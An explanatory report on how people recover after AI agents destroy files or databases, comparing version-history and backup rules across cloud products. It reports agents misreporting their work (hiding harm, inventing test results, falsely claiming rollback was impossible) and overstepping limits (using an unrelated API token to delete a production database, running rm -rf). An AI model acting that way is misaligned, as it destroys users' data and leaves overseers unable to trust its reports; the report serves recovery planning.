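When a mistake is discovered late, the backup may contain it too. In one of Yan's episodes, a shell command that Claude Code ran put an invisible null byte into a text file. The user found out days later, when Git began treating the file as binary. By then the corrupted file was in the version history, the synchronised copies and the backup, so restoring from the backup brought the corruption back. To recover a clean file, the user would have needed a copy from before the edit, and would have had to work out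 how far back to look.

Agents also often fail to report the harm they cause. In 68% of the reports that describe the agent's reaction, it carried on as though nothing had happened. It acknowledged the harm in 21% and made false claims, such as invented test results or recovery steps, in 11%. In Wang and colleagues' rebuilds, the agent's final message left out or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions with Gemini 3.5 Flash and in 18 of 49 with GPT-5.6-luna.

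### What owners managed to recover

Zhong and colleagues classed 40% of the reports with a known outcome as unrecoverable, 29% as hard to recover and 31% as easy. An easy recovery usually took something like a single `git checkout`, which brings back the last committed version of a file. A hard one took substantial work, such as rebuilding from backups. The unrecoverable 40% consists of total losses (23%), such as personal files with no backup, and partial losses (17%), such as work the user had not yet committed to Git. The researchers' remedy is a file system that holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them.

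Agent incidents cause data loss more often than disclosure, which no saved copy can reverse. Wang and colleagues' catalogue contains 72 incidents that caused harm outside tests and demonstrations. Data was lost in 32 of them and disclosed in ten. Only ten of the 72 involved an attacker, so better defences against hijacking would have prevented few of them.

Similar mistakes can have very different outcomes depending on whether another copy exists. When Gemini CLI deleted a developer's Git branch, the developer recovered it from a remote copy. In another of Yan's episodes, Claude Code tried to move some project folders, but the move failed because the destination wasn't empty. It then ran `rm -rf` on the originals, deleting five folders that the user had not backed up.

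In *Remediation*, Vanlightly describes a user who asked Gemini CLI to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent treated it as a success and moved each file to a place that didn't exist, which destroyed them one by one. When the user asked it to reverse the operation, the agent searched for the nonexistent folder and couldn't say where the files had gone. Vanlightly argues that recovery should not depend on the agent, because the false assumption that caused the mistake also misleads the repair.

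Another Gemini CLI user typed "STOP" when the agent began making edits nobody had requested. The agent stopped editing, then ran `git checkout` to reverse its changes without checking for unsaved work. The command was destructive here, although it made recovery easy in many of Zhong and colleagues' cases.

Lemkin recovered his data because he didn't believe Replit's agent, which told him that rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. LatestLY reproduces his next post, in which he wrote that Replit was wrong and "the rollback did work". Fortune describes the recovery as manual, which may just mean that he started the rollback himself. A user who believed the agent might have given up on recoverable data. Replit's documentation, which The Stack quotes, stated that a rollback includes database changes. According to NDTV, Replit's chief executive, Amjad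 Masad, said that users could restore a backup with one click. He promised to separate development databases from production ones.

The opposite error is to rely on a worthless copy. Wang and colleagues recreated an incident in which an agent copied files stored in iCloud and then deleted the originals. The files on the disk were empty placeholders, so the copies were empty too, yet passed the user's own check. Codex and Claude Code, running unattended, lost the files in all three of their sessions.

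Even successful recoveries took work. Yan rated the effort as low in one episode, moderate in 11, high in five and extreme in two, while the other 11 reports contained no details. Some users first had to work out which state was real. One person using the Codex desktop app finished a task, restarted twice, and found that an old checkpoint with a "Continue" button had replaced the newer conversation. The user didn't press it because that might have repeated work that had already taken effect.

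In October 2026 the Swedish broadcaster TV4 postponed a reality show, *The Challenge Sverige*, after losing the whole edited season. An AI agent may not have been involved. The newspaper Aftonbladet first reported, citing unnamed sources, that the production company had let an agent into its server and the agent had deleted everything. *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) reports that the sources put the loss at many hundreds of days of work, while TV4 confirmed only a "technical breakdown". *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that TV4's own investigation then blamed human error and a failed backup, and found no AI involvement. The raw footage survived, so the editors can recut the show. The premiere has moved to 2027 from 22 November, the date given in *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season* (Prada, 2026).

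Outsiders can't settle the dispute, since one side relies on anonymous sources and the other on the broadcaster's own account. But the damage depended more on the backup than on who deleted the files. With a working backup, the deletion would probably have caused a short delay, whether a person or an agent made the mistake.

### Why public reports cannot give failure rates

Zhong and colleagues' reports do not establish that 40% of agents' destructive mistakes are unrecoverable, or that an agent with more reports is more dangerous. Calculating a failure rate would require knowing how many tasks agents finished without incident, and nobody knows that number. Claude Code accounts for 97 of the reports and Gemini for 32, but the difference could be due entirely to how many people use each one.

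The count of failures is also incomplete. Someone who repairs the damage with one command has little reason to write about it, so the unrecoverable share is probably too high. On the other hand, forum posts also leave out damage that nobody notices.

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the measured rate of harm can depend on which records a collection contains. Of its 487 records, 336 describe cases where a generative AI system itself acted, and 81 of those (24%) involved real harm. Leaving out the ten websites that supplied the most records raises that share to 40%. Across the full registry, real harm occurred in 179 of 202 records of field events and safety failures, but in only five of 285 records of vulnerabilities and demonstrations. The overall percentage therefore mostly reflects how many security researchers' findings the registry includes.

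The same problem affects a comparison that would matter a lot for rollback. Real harm occurred in 54% of the records about fully autonomous systems and 8% of those about systems that need approval. The approval group contains only two records of field events or safety failures, so the difference may come from how the cases reached the registry rather than from approval itself. Kumar and colleagues point out that NASA's voluntary reporting system for aviation, which has long had the same limit, doesn't use its reports to estimate how often incidents happen.

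Anthropic can estimate how often agents take irreversible actions because it can sample its own traffic. Out of nearly a million tool calls, 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Most of those emails were presumably intended, so 0.8% isn't a failure rate. Claude also classified the calls from limited context, and it often can't tell whether the owner of a deleted file has another copy.

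### Expected loss with and without recovery

Without a measured failure rate, it is still possible to work out how much recovery changes the cost of a mistake. Let *p* be the chance that a task leads to a destructive error, *r* the chance that recovery works, *c* the cost of a successful recovery, and *L* the value lost if recovery fails. The expected loss per task is

*p*[*rc* + (1 − *r*)*L*]

In this example, which uses invented numbers, an agent works on a small firm's customer records. One task in a thousand goes badly wrong (*p* = 0.001), the records are worth $50,000, and restoring them costs $200 of someone's time. The last column of the table shows how many times more tasks the firm could delegate with recovery before its expected loss matched the loss without it.

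| Chance that recovery works | Expected loss per task | Increase in tasks that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $50.00 | None |
| 0.50 | $25.10 | 2-fold |
| 0.95 | $2.69 | 19-fold |
| 0.99 | $0.70 | 72-fold |

At *r* = 0.95, failed recoveries account for $2.50 of the $2.69, and successful ones account for the other 19 cents. Halving the cost of restoration would save less than ten cents per task, while raising its reliability to 0.99 would save about two dollars. When the work is worth much more than it costs to restore, a firm should therefore spend money on making recovery reliable before making it convenient.

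The chance of recovery, *r*, depends on retention, permissions, and whether the owner knows that a copy exists. For a user who believed Replit's agent that rollback was impossible and gave up, *r* would have been zero, even though rollback worked.

The formula treats recovery as all or nothing, but it can be partial. TV4, for example, lost the edit but kept the footage. The formula also ignores the cost of storing copies. And an average of $50 per task hides the size of a single loss, which is $50,000 once in every thousand tasks. A small firm might not survive that.

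### Does reliable undo lead people to delegate too much?

People who trust undo may delegate more work and check less of it, and the extra mistakes could cancel out the benefit of undo. *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally and An, 2026) gives some reason to expect this. In the study, 20 university students completed five everyday tasks with OpenClaw. They gave the agent wide freedom on low-stakes tasks but wanted to confirm actions that were irreversible and visible to others. Their trust fell most on a moderate-stakes email task, rather than on a high-stakes task whose result they could verify. If people hold back because an action is irreversible, making it reversible should lead them to delegate more.

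In the example, though, the firm's exposure would have to rise about 19-fold to cancel the gain. For comparison, the share of Claude Code sessions that run on full automatic approval roughly doubles as users gain experience. That doubling is unrelated to undo and reflects only one kind of delegation, but it suggests that a 19-fold increase would be unusual.

But smaller changes can add up. Suppose that, with undo in place, the firm delegates three times as many tasks, checks them so loosely that the chance of an error triples, and lets the agent work on records worth twice as much. The expected loss for each task it used to delegate is then 3 × 0.003 × (0.95 × $200 + 0.05 × $100,000), or $46.71, which wipes out nearly all of the gain from undo. If recovery works only half the time, doubling the number of tasks alone cancels the gain. The firm may still benefit overall, because the extra tasks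 also produce useful work.

The danger is greatest when people think undo covers more than it does. Backups can't make a disclosed salary list confidential again, so *r* is zero however good the firm's backups are. Waghmare and Sufi conclude that having an undo command is not enough to justify letting an agent act alone. They also want evidence that the recovery path works and that using it won't destroy later work.

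The objection also depends on people being careful when they have no undo, and many aren't. One user of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, turned off its delete protection so the agent could remove duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project.

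## How document and file tools keep and restore earlier versions

People whose AI agent has damaged a document usually look for an earlier version in the product that stores it. The table compares the version history rules of five widely used products. SharePoint is Microsoft's system for sharing files within an organisation, and OneDrive is its storage for individual users. Notion combines notes, documents and simple databases. Airtable stores tables of records in collections called bases.

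| Tool | What creates a version | How long versions last | What a restore does to the current version | Can a program restore? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Docs, Sheets and Slides | A change to the content, though Google may merge versions | No stated period | Puts the older version in its place | Only by exporting the old version and uploading it |
| Other files uploaded to Google Drive | An upload of new content | Typically 30 days, or less past 100 versions; indefinitely for up to 200 marked "Keep Forever" | Makes it an earlier version, once someone uploads the old copy | Only by downloading the old version and uploading it |
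| SharePoint and OneDrive | A saved change | Up to 500 versions, thinned with age, or a limit set by an administrator; 30 days on personal OneDrive | Makes it an earlier version | Yes, with one call |
| Dropbox | A change that reaches Dropbox | 30, 180 or 365 days, depending on the plan | Puts the older version in its place, under the same name | Yes, with one call |
| Notion | Every ten minutes of active editing, and two minutes after the last edit | 7, 30 or 90 days or without limit, depending on the plan | Keeps it in the history | Yes, since November 2026 |
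| Airtable | Regular use of the base, or a person's request | Two weeks to three years, depending on the plan | Leaves it alone and creates a second base | Airtable describes only steps in its apps |

### What creates a version

Dropbox comes closest to keeping every version. According to its help page *How to recover older versions of files*, it keeps snapshots of all changes to the files in an account. But Dropbox can record only the changes that reach it, and an older help page, *Version history*, explains that several saves made offline don't each get a version. An agent that rewrites a file 50 times on a disconnected laptop would probably add only one version to the history.

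Google Drive creates a history entry each time the content of a Docs, Sheets or Slides file changes, but Google warns that it may merge these entries. A developer's blog, hawksey.info, describes this as a problem when several editors make changes within about 20 minutes. If a document's owner stops typing at 11:00 and an agent starts rewriting it at 11:05, one merged entry could cover both sets of edits, leaving no separate record of the owner's version.

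Notion saves a version every ten minutes while someone is editing a page and another two minutes after the last edit, according to Notion's *Delete & restore content*. Suppose it saves a version at 11:00 and the owner types until 11:08. If an agent starts editing at 11:09, the pause is too short to trigger a new version, so the latest one without the agent's edits is probably from 11:00. If the agent starts at 11:11, there should be a version with everything the owner wrote. Waiting a few minutes before handing over the page can therefore save eight minutes' work.

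The gaps are much wider in Airtable, which takes automatic snapshots according to how much people use a base. A busy base will likely get at least one a day. If the last snapshot was at 18:00 yesterday and an agent damages the base at 15:00 today, the snapshot is missing 21 hours of work.

Airtable also records changes to each record, including those that programs make through its API (application programming interface, the set of requests it accepts from other software). This revision history is much more detailed than the snapshots, but people can only read it, one record at a time. If an agent overwrites a column in 3,000 records, the old values may all be there, but someone has to open 3,000 histories and put them back. This limit is Airtable's choice, since AppSheet, a rival tool from Google, lets users undo changes to rows and columns for up to 30 days, according to Google's *View the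 change history, undo changes, and restore tables*.

### When the retention period starts

Products that keep a 30-day history may count the 30 days from when someone saved a version or from when a newer version replaced it.

For an uploaded file in Drive, Google keeps an earlier version for 30 days, counted from the upload of newer content. If an agent overwrites a contract on 1 December that its owner last saved in March, the March text should last until about the end of December. SharePoint works the same way when an administrator sets an expiry period, which runs from the date a version became historical, according to Microsoft's *Overview of version history limits for document libraries and OneDrive*.

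Dropbox appears to count the recovery window from the day a version was saved. On its 30-day plans, the March version would then be out of reach as soon as the agent overwrote it. A user, ralf02, described a similar loss in *I edited an old document today, but I can't restore it*, a 2026 thread on Dropbox's forum. The user had opened a document several years old to use as a template, changed it and pressed "Save", and the original wasn't in the version history. An experienced forum volunteer replied that a file left unchanged for longer than the plan's window has no recoverable version from before the edit. The same volunteer told j_moore, in *Has Dropbox changed how version history works?*, that Dropbox used to count from the edit but changed the rule years ago.

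According to Dropbox's help page, users can recover versions "made within the last 30 days", which is consistent with the volunteer's answer, though a volunteer doesn't speak for the company. This rule matters a lot for agents because people often ask them to tidy old folders. Baude recovered his 2023 lecture notes after they were deleted, but if Claude had overwritten them instead, Dropbox might have had no earlier version to restore.

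Paying Dropbox for a longer history after an accident doesn't help, because the longer period starts on the day of the upgrade. A customer who moves from 30 days to 180 has to wait another 150 days for the full window.

### How SharePoint thins old versions

SharePoint's recommended "automatic" setting keeps many recent versions and fewer old ones. Microsoft's *Plan version storage on document libraries (Preview)* gives the schedule:

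- For the first 30 days, SharePoint keeps every version, up to 500.
- From 30 to 60 days, it keeps one version per hour.
- From 60 to 180 days, it keeps one per day.
- After 180 days, it keeps one per week until the file reaches 500 versions in total.

If a report gets one new version an hour, eight hours a day, five days a week, then after a year the automatic setting would have kept about 170 versions from the latest 30 days, another 170 from the 30 days before that, 86 daily versions and 26 weekly ones. These 450 or so versions cover the whole year. A plain limit of 500 versions, with no thinning, would cover only the latest twelve and a half weeks.

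Thinning old versions makes recovery less precise. Someone who discovers after 70 days that an agent damaged a file at 15:00 can restore only a version from the start of a day, and loses any good edits made between then and 15:00. Thinning makes no difference when people notice the damage within a month.

Administrators can instead set a maximum number of versions, with or without an expiry date. In Microsoft's example, a file accumulates 500 versions between May and July and then has no more edits. A limit of 500 without expiry keeps them all, but adding a 60-day expiry eventually removes all the earlier versions. The automatic setting uses 96% less version storage over six months than the limit without expiry, and always keeps some earlier versions.

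When a user deletes an old version in SharePoint, it goes to the site's recycle bin, where someone can still recover it, but versions that SharePoint removes because of a limit bypass the bin. According to Microsoft's *FAQs*, expired versions may not be permanently removed until a couple of days after their expiry date, but recovery plans should not rely on this delay.

If a retention policy or legal hold applies to a file, SharePoint ignores the version limits and keeps the versions until the retention period ends or someone lifts the hold.

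OneDrive for work or school follows the SharePoint settings, so the fixed 30 days in Microsoft's *Restore a previous version of a file stored in OneDrive* probably describes personal accounts. Administrators can also turn versioning off for work accounts, so it helps to check one file's version history before giving an agent access to a folder.

### What a restore does to the current version

To restore an earlier version of a file in OneDrive, a user right-clicks the file, selects "Version history", opens the menu beside the version they want and clicks "Restore". That version becomes the current one, and the version it replaced moves to second in the list, so a user who picks the wrong version can repeat the steps with another. Notion also keeps the replaced version of a page in its history, so users can reverse a restore.

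To restore an older version of a file in Dropbox, the user clicks "Roll back to this version" twice. The older version replaces the current one under the same name, then syncs to the user's computers. Dropbox's instructions don't cover what happens to the replaced version, but Dropbox presumably keeps it, since a rollback is a change like any other.

Google's *Find what's changed in a file* gives similar steps for Docs, Sheets and Slides: open "Version history", choose a version and click "Restore this version". It also doesn't explain what happens to the text being replaced. A cautious owner can instead choose "Make a copy" beside the old version, which opens it as a separate document and leaves the current one unchanged. Copying is also better when the agent made both good and bad edits, because the owner can compare the two documents.

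Each row of a Notion database is also a page that can hold its own text. Restoring the database brings back its pages and their properties, such as dates and status labels, but does not restore the text inside each page. If an agent has rewritten the text of 80 project pages, someone has to restore each page separately.

Airtable restores a snapshot by creating a second base instead of overwriting the damaged one, so a restore can't destroy anything. The records, tables and views keep their identifiers, but the new base gets its own, so scripts and connected services that refer to the old base identifier will keep reading and changing the damaged base until someone redirects them. The new base includes comments on records but no revision history. It may also lack attachments if the snapshot was taken while the customer was on a plan that kept attachments for a shorter period.

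Grist, another table tool, lets a user who opens an old snapshot either replace the current version with it or save it as a new document (*Automatic Backups*).

### Restoring from a program

When a tool has no restore call, people have to restore files by hand, which is manageable if an agent has damaged one file but a problem if it has damaged 300. OneDrive's interface, for example, restores the version history of only one file at a time.

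A program can restore an earlier version by sending Microsoft a request that identifies the file and the version. Microsoft then creates a new version with the old content and keeps all the existing ones. For each of the 300 files, a short script could find the last version from before 11:05 and restore it.

Dropbox has a restore call too, but its version list can include versions that can't be restored. In *Problem with list_revisions and revision download of very old files*, 오부경 requested the versions of a file more than a year old. Dropbox returned the whole history and marked every version as downloadable, but the download failed with a "not found" error, and so did the restore attempt. The website showed only the current version. A recovery script should therefore try to fetch the old content before it reports that a file can be recovered.

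Google Drive's API has no call for restoring an earlier version of a file. Google's *Manage file revisions* covers listing, fetching, downloading, publishing and deleting versions, as well as changing their settings. To restore an uploaded file, a program has to download the old version and upload it again as the newest one. Drive allows downloads only of versions marked "Keep Forever", so if the old version isn't marked, the program has to mark it first, which works as long as Drive hasn't removed it.

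A program restores an earlier version of a Google document by exporting that version to another format and importing the result, which can change the document. PolicyLayer describes a third-party tool that gives agents a `restoreRevision` command for Drive, with a warning that Docs, Sheets and Slides may lose some formatting. The "Restore this version" button in the editor avoids this problem, so a person should do the restore when layout matters.

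A program may also fail to find a version that exists. Google warns that the list of versions it returns to programs can be incomplete for frequently edited documents and may omit the oldest version. An agent that reports from this list that the original is gone could be as wrong as Replit's agent was about its database. The owner should check the history in the editor, which may show more.

In April 2026, Google released a preview of an MCP server for Drive. Google says agents can use it to search for, read and create files, but does not mention restoring versions.

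Agents could edit, and so overwrite, Notion pages before they had a dedicated tool for restoring past versions. Notion's *Changelog* lists tools for moving pages and databases to the trash from 13 October 2026, viewing a past version from 27 October, listing the changes between two times from 29 October, and restoring a past version from 3 November.

### How quickly an agent can use up a history

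A limit on the number of versions is generous for people and can be tight for agents. If an agent saves a new version every *Δ* seconds and the product keeps *N* versions, the state from before the run is at risk after about

*t* = *N* × *Δ*

If an agent saves a file every ten seconds, Drive's 100 unmarked versions go back about 17 minutes, and SharePoint's 500 go back about 83 minutes.

A short or empty version history at the start doesn't give the owner more time to restore the file. The pre-run state is the newest version when the agent starts, so the tool removes any older versions first, and the agent's saves then fill the list until the pre-run state is the oldest. Microsoft states that SharePoint removes the oldest versions first, about 20 with each update, until the file is within its limit. Google warns only that Drive may remove unmarked versions early when a file has 100 of them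 and someone uploads another.

Claude Code's longest stretches of uninterrupted work last more than 45 minutes. An agent that saved a file every ten seconds for 45 minutes would create 270 versions, which is well past Drive's limit but within SharePoint's. An owner who returns after lunch could find that Drive no longer has the morning's version, even though it usually keeps versions for 30 days.

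Saving less often helps only if the gaps between saves are long. A process that runs all the time would have to wait 7.2 hours between saves for Drive's 100 versions to cover the full 30 days. With 500 versions, it would have to wait about 86 minutes. A scheduled agent that updates the same uploaded spreadsheet every hour would reach Drive's 100-version limit in just over four days.

The calculation assumes that every save becomes a separate version. This is most likely when an agent uploads the whole file each time, for example after filling in each row of a spreadsheet. The agent could instead work on a local copy and upload it once at the end, which would use up one version rather than hundreds.

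The calculation doesn't apply to products that batch saves or don't limit the number of versions. Notion creates about nine versions during 83 minutes of constant editing, and it limits how many days it keeps them. Dropbox also limits versions by age, so a burst of saves shouldn't push out a recent one. Google Docs may merge an agent's many small edits into a few entries.

Nextcloud, an open-source file server, deletes versions that were saved too close together. According to an older Nextcloud manual, *Version control*, it keeps one version per minute for the first hour, one per hour for the first 24 hours and one per day for the first 30 days. Nextcloud would soon reduce an agent's 500 saves to a few dozen versions at most. This protects older history from a burst of saves, but Nextcloud may also delete the last version from before the agent's run. If the owner saved at 10:40 and the agent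 started at 10:50, Nextcloud may later keep only one version from that hour, and it could be the agent's.

### Protecting a version before the run

For an uploaded file in Drive, a few extra requests remove the risk:

1. Before the agent starts, a program lists the file's versions and notes the identifier of the current one.
2. It sets that version's `keepForever` field to true.
3. The agent does its work, however many times it saves.
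4. If the result is bad, the program downloads the marked version and uploads it as the newest one.

The marked version doesn't count towards the 100, and Drive won't remove it after 30 days, but it does use the owner's storage. Marking a 20-megabyte presentation before each of 200 runs would use 4 gigabytes and reach the file's limit of 200 marked versions. A program can also mark a version while uploading it, using a setting that Google describes for an earlier edition of the API.

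In Google Docs, where "Keep Forever" doesn't work, the owner can name the current version before the agent's run, which stops Google from merging it with later edits. A document can have up to 40 named versions and a spreadsheet up to 15. Naming a version of the same spreadsheet before a run each working day would use up the limit in three weeks, so it makes sense to reserve names for large or risky jobs.

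Airtable's equivalent is a manual snapshot. People typically have to wait a few hours between snapshots, so someone who took one at 09:00 may not be able to take another before an agent starts at 10:00. Notion lets people bookmark and name a version, but doesn't promise to keep it beyond the plan's normal period. SharePoint's retention policies can protect every version of a file, but they are a tool for administrators and too cumbersome for a single afternoon's work.

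A plain copy of the file works in all five products and is the best choice for an old file in Dropbox. The copy doesn't depend on the version history, so it doesn't matter when the file was last saved or how many saves come later. However, an agent with access to the whole folder can damage the copy too.

### What version history leaves out

Version history covers a document's content, but agents can now also change who can read it, its comments and which folder it is in.

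The most serious gap in version history is sharing settings. Google's *Changes and revisions overview* defines a file's access control list, which records who may open or edit it, separately from its revisions. An owner who restores last week's text may therefore not get last week's sharing settings back. This used to matter less, because few assistants could change those settings. Google's *New* (2026) announced a set of tools through which agents can work in Google's office programs, and Google lists "permissions management" among the functions for Drive. Anyone who lets an agent use these functions should first save a copy of the access list. The owner can then use it to remove people the agent added, but can't undo what those people have already read.

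Each product handles comments differently. Airtable keeps them until someone deletes them and includes them in its snapshots. In Notion, tools released in October 2026 let an agent delete a comment or rewrite one its user wrote, but the release included no tool to restore the original. Google's instructions for restoring a document don't mention comments, so owners who rely on comments as a record of decisions should test a restore on a copy first.

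These histories don't cover sent messages or calendar entries. Google's new tools give agents read and write access to Gmail, and agents have been able to manage calendar events through Notion since 16 October, but Notion's version tools cover only pages and databases. If an agent moves twelve meetings, the page history won't contain the old times, so the agent or its owner has to record them before the first change.

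Deleted folders and pages go to the trash, which often keeps them for a different length of time than the tool keeps old versions. Airtable keeps deleted records, fields, tables and views for seven days and deleted bases for 30, so an owner has less time to notice that an agent has removed 400 records than that it has removed the whole base. Customers on the top plan can extend the period for bases to as much as 180 days, but they can't change the one for records. After seven days, the owner needs a snapshot to restore deleted records.

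Microsoft's API lets a program restore an old version of a work file with one call, but the *driveItem* call that retrieves a deleted file from the recycle bin works only for personal OneDrive accounts. If an agent overwrites some of a company's files and deletes others, a script using these two calls can repair the overwritten files, but someone has to restore the deleted ones from the bin by hand.

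If an agent damaged a page before deleting it, the owner needs the trash to recover the page and the version history to undo the damage. Notion keeps a page's history with the page, and restoring a Grist document from the trash also restores its snapshots. Dropbox can't restore earlier versions of a permanently deleted file. It also keeps no version history for web-based files that appear in a Dropbox folder, such as Google Docs, so their owners have to use the history in Google's editor.

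Notion keeps deleted pages in the trash for 30 days by default, and workspace owners can still access them for another 30 days. It also backs up its database and can restore content from the past 30 days on request. Programs can't permanently delete pages through Notion's API, so an agent that works only through the API can move many pages to the trash but can't empty it.

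## Delayed deletion and backups in cloud storage and databases

Companies often rent the databases and storage behind their products from a cloud provider, and programs can create or delete them through the provider's API. An agent with a powerful enough credential can delete all of a company's records in one request. The company can then recover only the records that remain in copies the request didn't delete.

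### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS, which makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles, kept its database on Railway, a cloud hosting company. On 24 April 2026, its coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in the staging environment, where the company tests changes away from its live system. The founder, Jer Crane, wrote the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent had hit a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, the virtual disk that holds a database. The agent found a Railway API token in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed deletions. The volume held the live database, and deleting it took nine seconds.

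Railway gave its account a few days later in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The API call, `volumeDelete`, ran immediately and had no undo, whereas anyone who deleted the same volume in Railway's dashboard would have had 48 hours to undo it. The call also set off a cascading delete, which removes the records that depend on a deleted item, and made the volume's backups look unavailable. But Railway keeps separate off-site "disaster backups" for every customer in case a data centre fails, and it apparently used these to restore PocketOS's data.

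Crane's first post was bleaker. He wrote that the call had destroyed all the volume's backups, that the newest copy he could recover was three months old, and that after more than 30 hours Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover newer data. PocketOS restored the old copy. On Saturday, renters arrived to collect their cars, but the rental firms that used PocketOS had no record of the bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild them from payment histories, calendars and emails.

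On Sunday Crane reported that Railway had recovered the data. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, quotes him as crediting Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, with restoring it within 30 minutes of finding out. Cooper also says it took 30 minutes, counted from when he and Crane connected. This timing is hard to reconcile with Crane's first post, where Crane says he alerted Cooper on X within ten minutes of the deletion and quotes a reply. Either way, the restore was quick, and most of the outage was spent waiting for someone at Railway to do it.

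Crane was wrong that no recent copy survived, but the ordinary backups were deleted along with the volume, as Crane said. Railway's post-incident guide, *Back Up and Restore Postgres*, still warns that wiping a volume deletes all of its backups. Crane also wrote that every Railway token gave full access, while Abdelwahab says that narrower ones existed but Railway's process for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious.

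Railway's staff already knew that the API skipped the delay. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, antjanlaban (2026) reported in *Postgress volume lost* that they had deleted the wrong production volume with the same call. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard. The employee didn't mention disaster backups, although Abdelwahab says Railway keeps them for everyone. The customer had another thread open about the loss, so the public exchange may be incomplete.

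After the PocketOS case, Railway made or promised several changes:

- API calls that delete a volume now start the same 48-hour delay as the dashboard, as Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced on 1 May.
- Railway now also delays deleting the volume's backups.
- Abdelwahab promised another look at how customers create tokens, so that they can see how much access each one gives.
- On 15 May, Railway listed point-in-time recovery for PostgreSQL databases, which can return a database to a chosen second.

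### How delayed deletion works

To the person clicking "delete", a 48-hour delay looks like a simple timer. The provider has to keep that timer running through server restarts, let people cancel it, and then remove the data from several systems. Abdelwahab, in *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, describes how the dashboard does this:

1. Railway checks that the user may access the environment. For a destructive change, the user must also be an administrator and pass two-factor authentication if the account has it.
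2. It writes a deletion time, 48 hours ahead, in the volume's record. The data stay on the disk.
3. It emails the administrators.
4. It waits until someone cancels or the time runs out.
5. If someone cancels, it clears the deletion time and restores the volume to its environment.
6. If nobody does, it detaches the volume from the services that use it, erases the data from the disk and cleans up its records.

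Railway runs these steps in Temporal, a program that logs each step of a long process. If a server crashes on the second day, Temporal can resume the wait from where it stopped.

If something goes wrong during the process, the published code clears the deletion time and reports the failure. However, the code that starts the process deletes the volume immediately if the request doesn't specify a delay or lacks the user's details or the number of the change. A safer design would reject an incomplete request or apply the delay anyway. Abdelwahab doesn't say whether the call in the PocketOS case went through this code.

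The delay also has to cover everything that depends on the volume, including its backups. If a provider keeps a deleted volume for 48 hours but deletes its backups immediately, cancelling the deletion restores only the volume's latest state. If an agent corrupted the database an hour before deleting it, the restored data will be corrupted too.

Forty-eight hours is short for a company that closes at weekends. If an agent deletes a volume at 16:00 on Friday, Railway erases it at 16:00 on Sunday, so someone has to read the email before then. Crane noticed within minutes, but a company might not miss an archive or a reporting database until the next working day.

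A delay on one kind of deletion doesn't protect against others. In *Accidental Deletions of live Environment* (ebuka101), a customer who had read Abdelwahab's engineering post asked Railway to restore a live environment that an engineer had deleted a day earlier, and was told that the 48-hour window didn't apply to whole environments. In *Production Data Loss* (2026), muckenhammer-create was told in May that the window covers deleted volumes but not wiped ones, although the effect on the owner is the same.

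Agents can also destroy data without deleting the volume. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, docrocket-mad describes losing a business's bookings, customers and financial records to a database command that removes a group of tables and everything that depends on them. docrocket-mad cited the PocketOS recovery and asked for the same help. A reply on the forum explained that Railway's safeguards cover the deletion of a volume, and this volume was intact. The database had carried out a valid command. docrocket-mad had no backups of their own, so they had to try to decode the database's log of changes.

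### Point-in-time recovery

Many databases write each change to a log before they apply it to the tables, so that they can recover after a crash. The same log makes point-in-time recovery possible. If the provider also stores the log elsewhere, it can restore the database by starting from a complete copy, called the base copy, and replaying the log up to the moment the owner chooses.

RDS, the managed database service from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, restores a database to a chosen time by starting from the snapshot closest to that time, according to AWS's *Why does the point-in-time restore of my Amazon RDS DB instance take*. Railway makes a full base copy every week and a smaller daily copy of only the changes. It keeps the last four full copies, which gives a recovery window of about four weeks.

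Suppose a shop's database receives an order every ten seconds. The shop makes a complete copy every night at 02:00 and another every hour, and it stores the log separately. At 14:03:07 an agent drops the orders table, deleting it and all its rows. The owner notices at 14:20.

| Method | What the owner gets back | Orders missing |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelling a delayed deletion | Nothing, because nobody deleted the volume | All |
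| The nightly copy | The table as of 02:00:00 | About 4,340 |
| The latest hourly copy | The table as of 14:00:00 | About 18 |
| Point-in-time recovery to 14:03:06 | The table as of 14:03:06 | One at most |
| Point-in-time recovery to 14:03:08 | A database without the table, because the replay includes the drop | All |

The last two rows show why the exact time matters. The database's log can help identify it, as can the agent's record of its tool calls if that includes timestamps. If the agent changed rows over half an hour instead of dropping a table, there may be no single point in time to restore to that includes all the good changes and none of the bad ones.

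The choice of base copy affects only how long the restore takes. The database has to replay twelve hours of changes if it starts from the 02:00 copy and about three minutes if it starts from the 14:00 copy, but both restores return it to its state at 14:03:06.

The log also has to reach separate storage before it can be used for a restore. RDS uploads it every five minutes, according to AWS's *Restoring a DB instance to a specified time for Amazon RDS*. If the last upload was at 14:00 and the owner tries to restore at 14:04, they may not yet be able to go back to the moment before the drop. If only a table was dropped, the database is still running and the owner can wait for the next upload. But if the whole database disappears at 14:03:07, the orders since 14:00 could be lost.

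RDS and Railway both restore to a new database and leave the damaged one alone. The owner can check the restored orders table and copy it into the live database, preserving changes made to other tables since 14:03. With Railway's ordinary volume backups, the restored copy replaces the current volume, which Railway detaches and keeps. Railway also removes every backup newer than the one restored, so an owner who isn't sure when the damage began should start with the newest backup and work backwards.

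Point-in-time recovery can't restore a database to a time before the feature was enabled. On Railway, the recovery window begins with the first base backup taken after someone enables the feature, so enabling it after an agent drops a table won't bring the table back.

### Object versioning

Cloud storage services such as Amazon S3 keep files as "objects" in containers called buckets, which companies use for data such as uploads, exports and database backups. When versioning is on, uploading a file under an existing name adds a new version instead of replacing the old one. A delete request adds a delete marker, a placeholder that makes the object appear deleted in ordinary requests.

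Suppose an owner uploads a report at 09:00, and an agent overwrites it at 11:05 and deletes it at 11:06.

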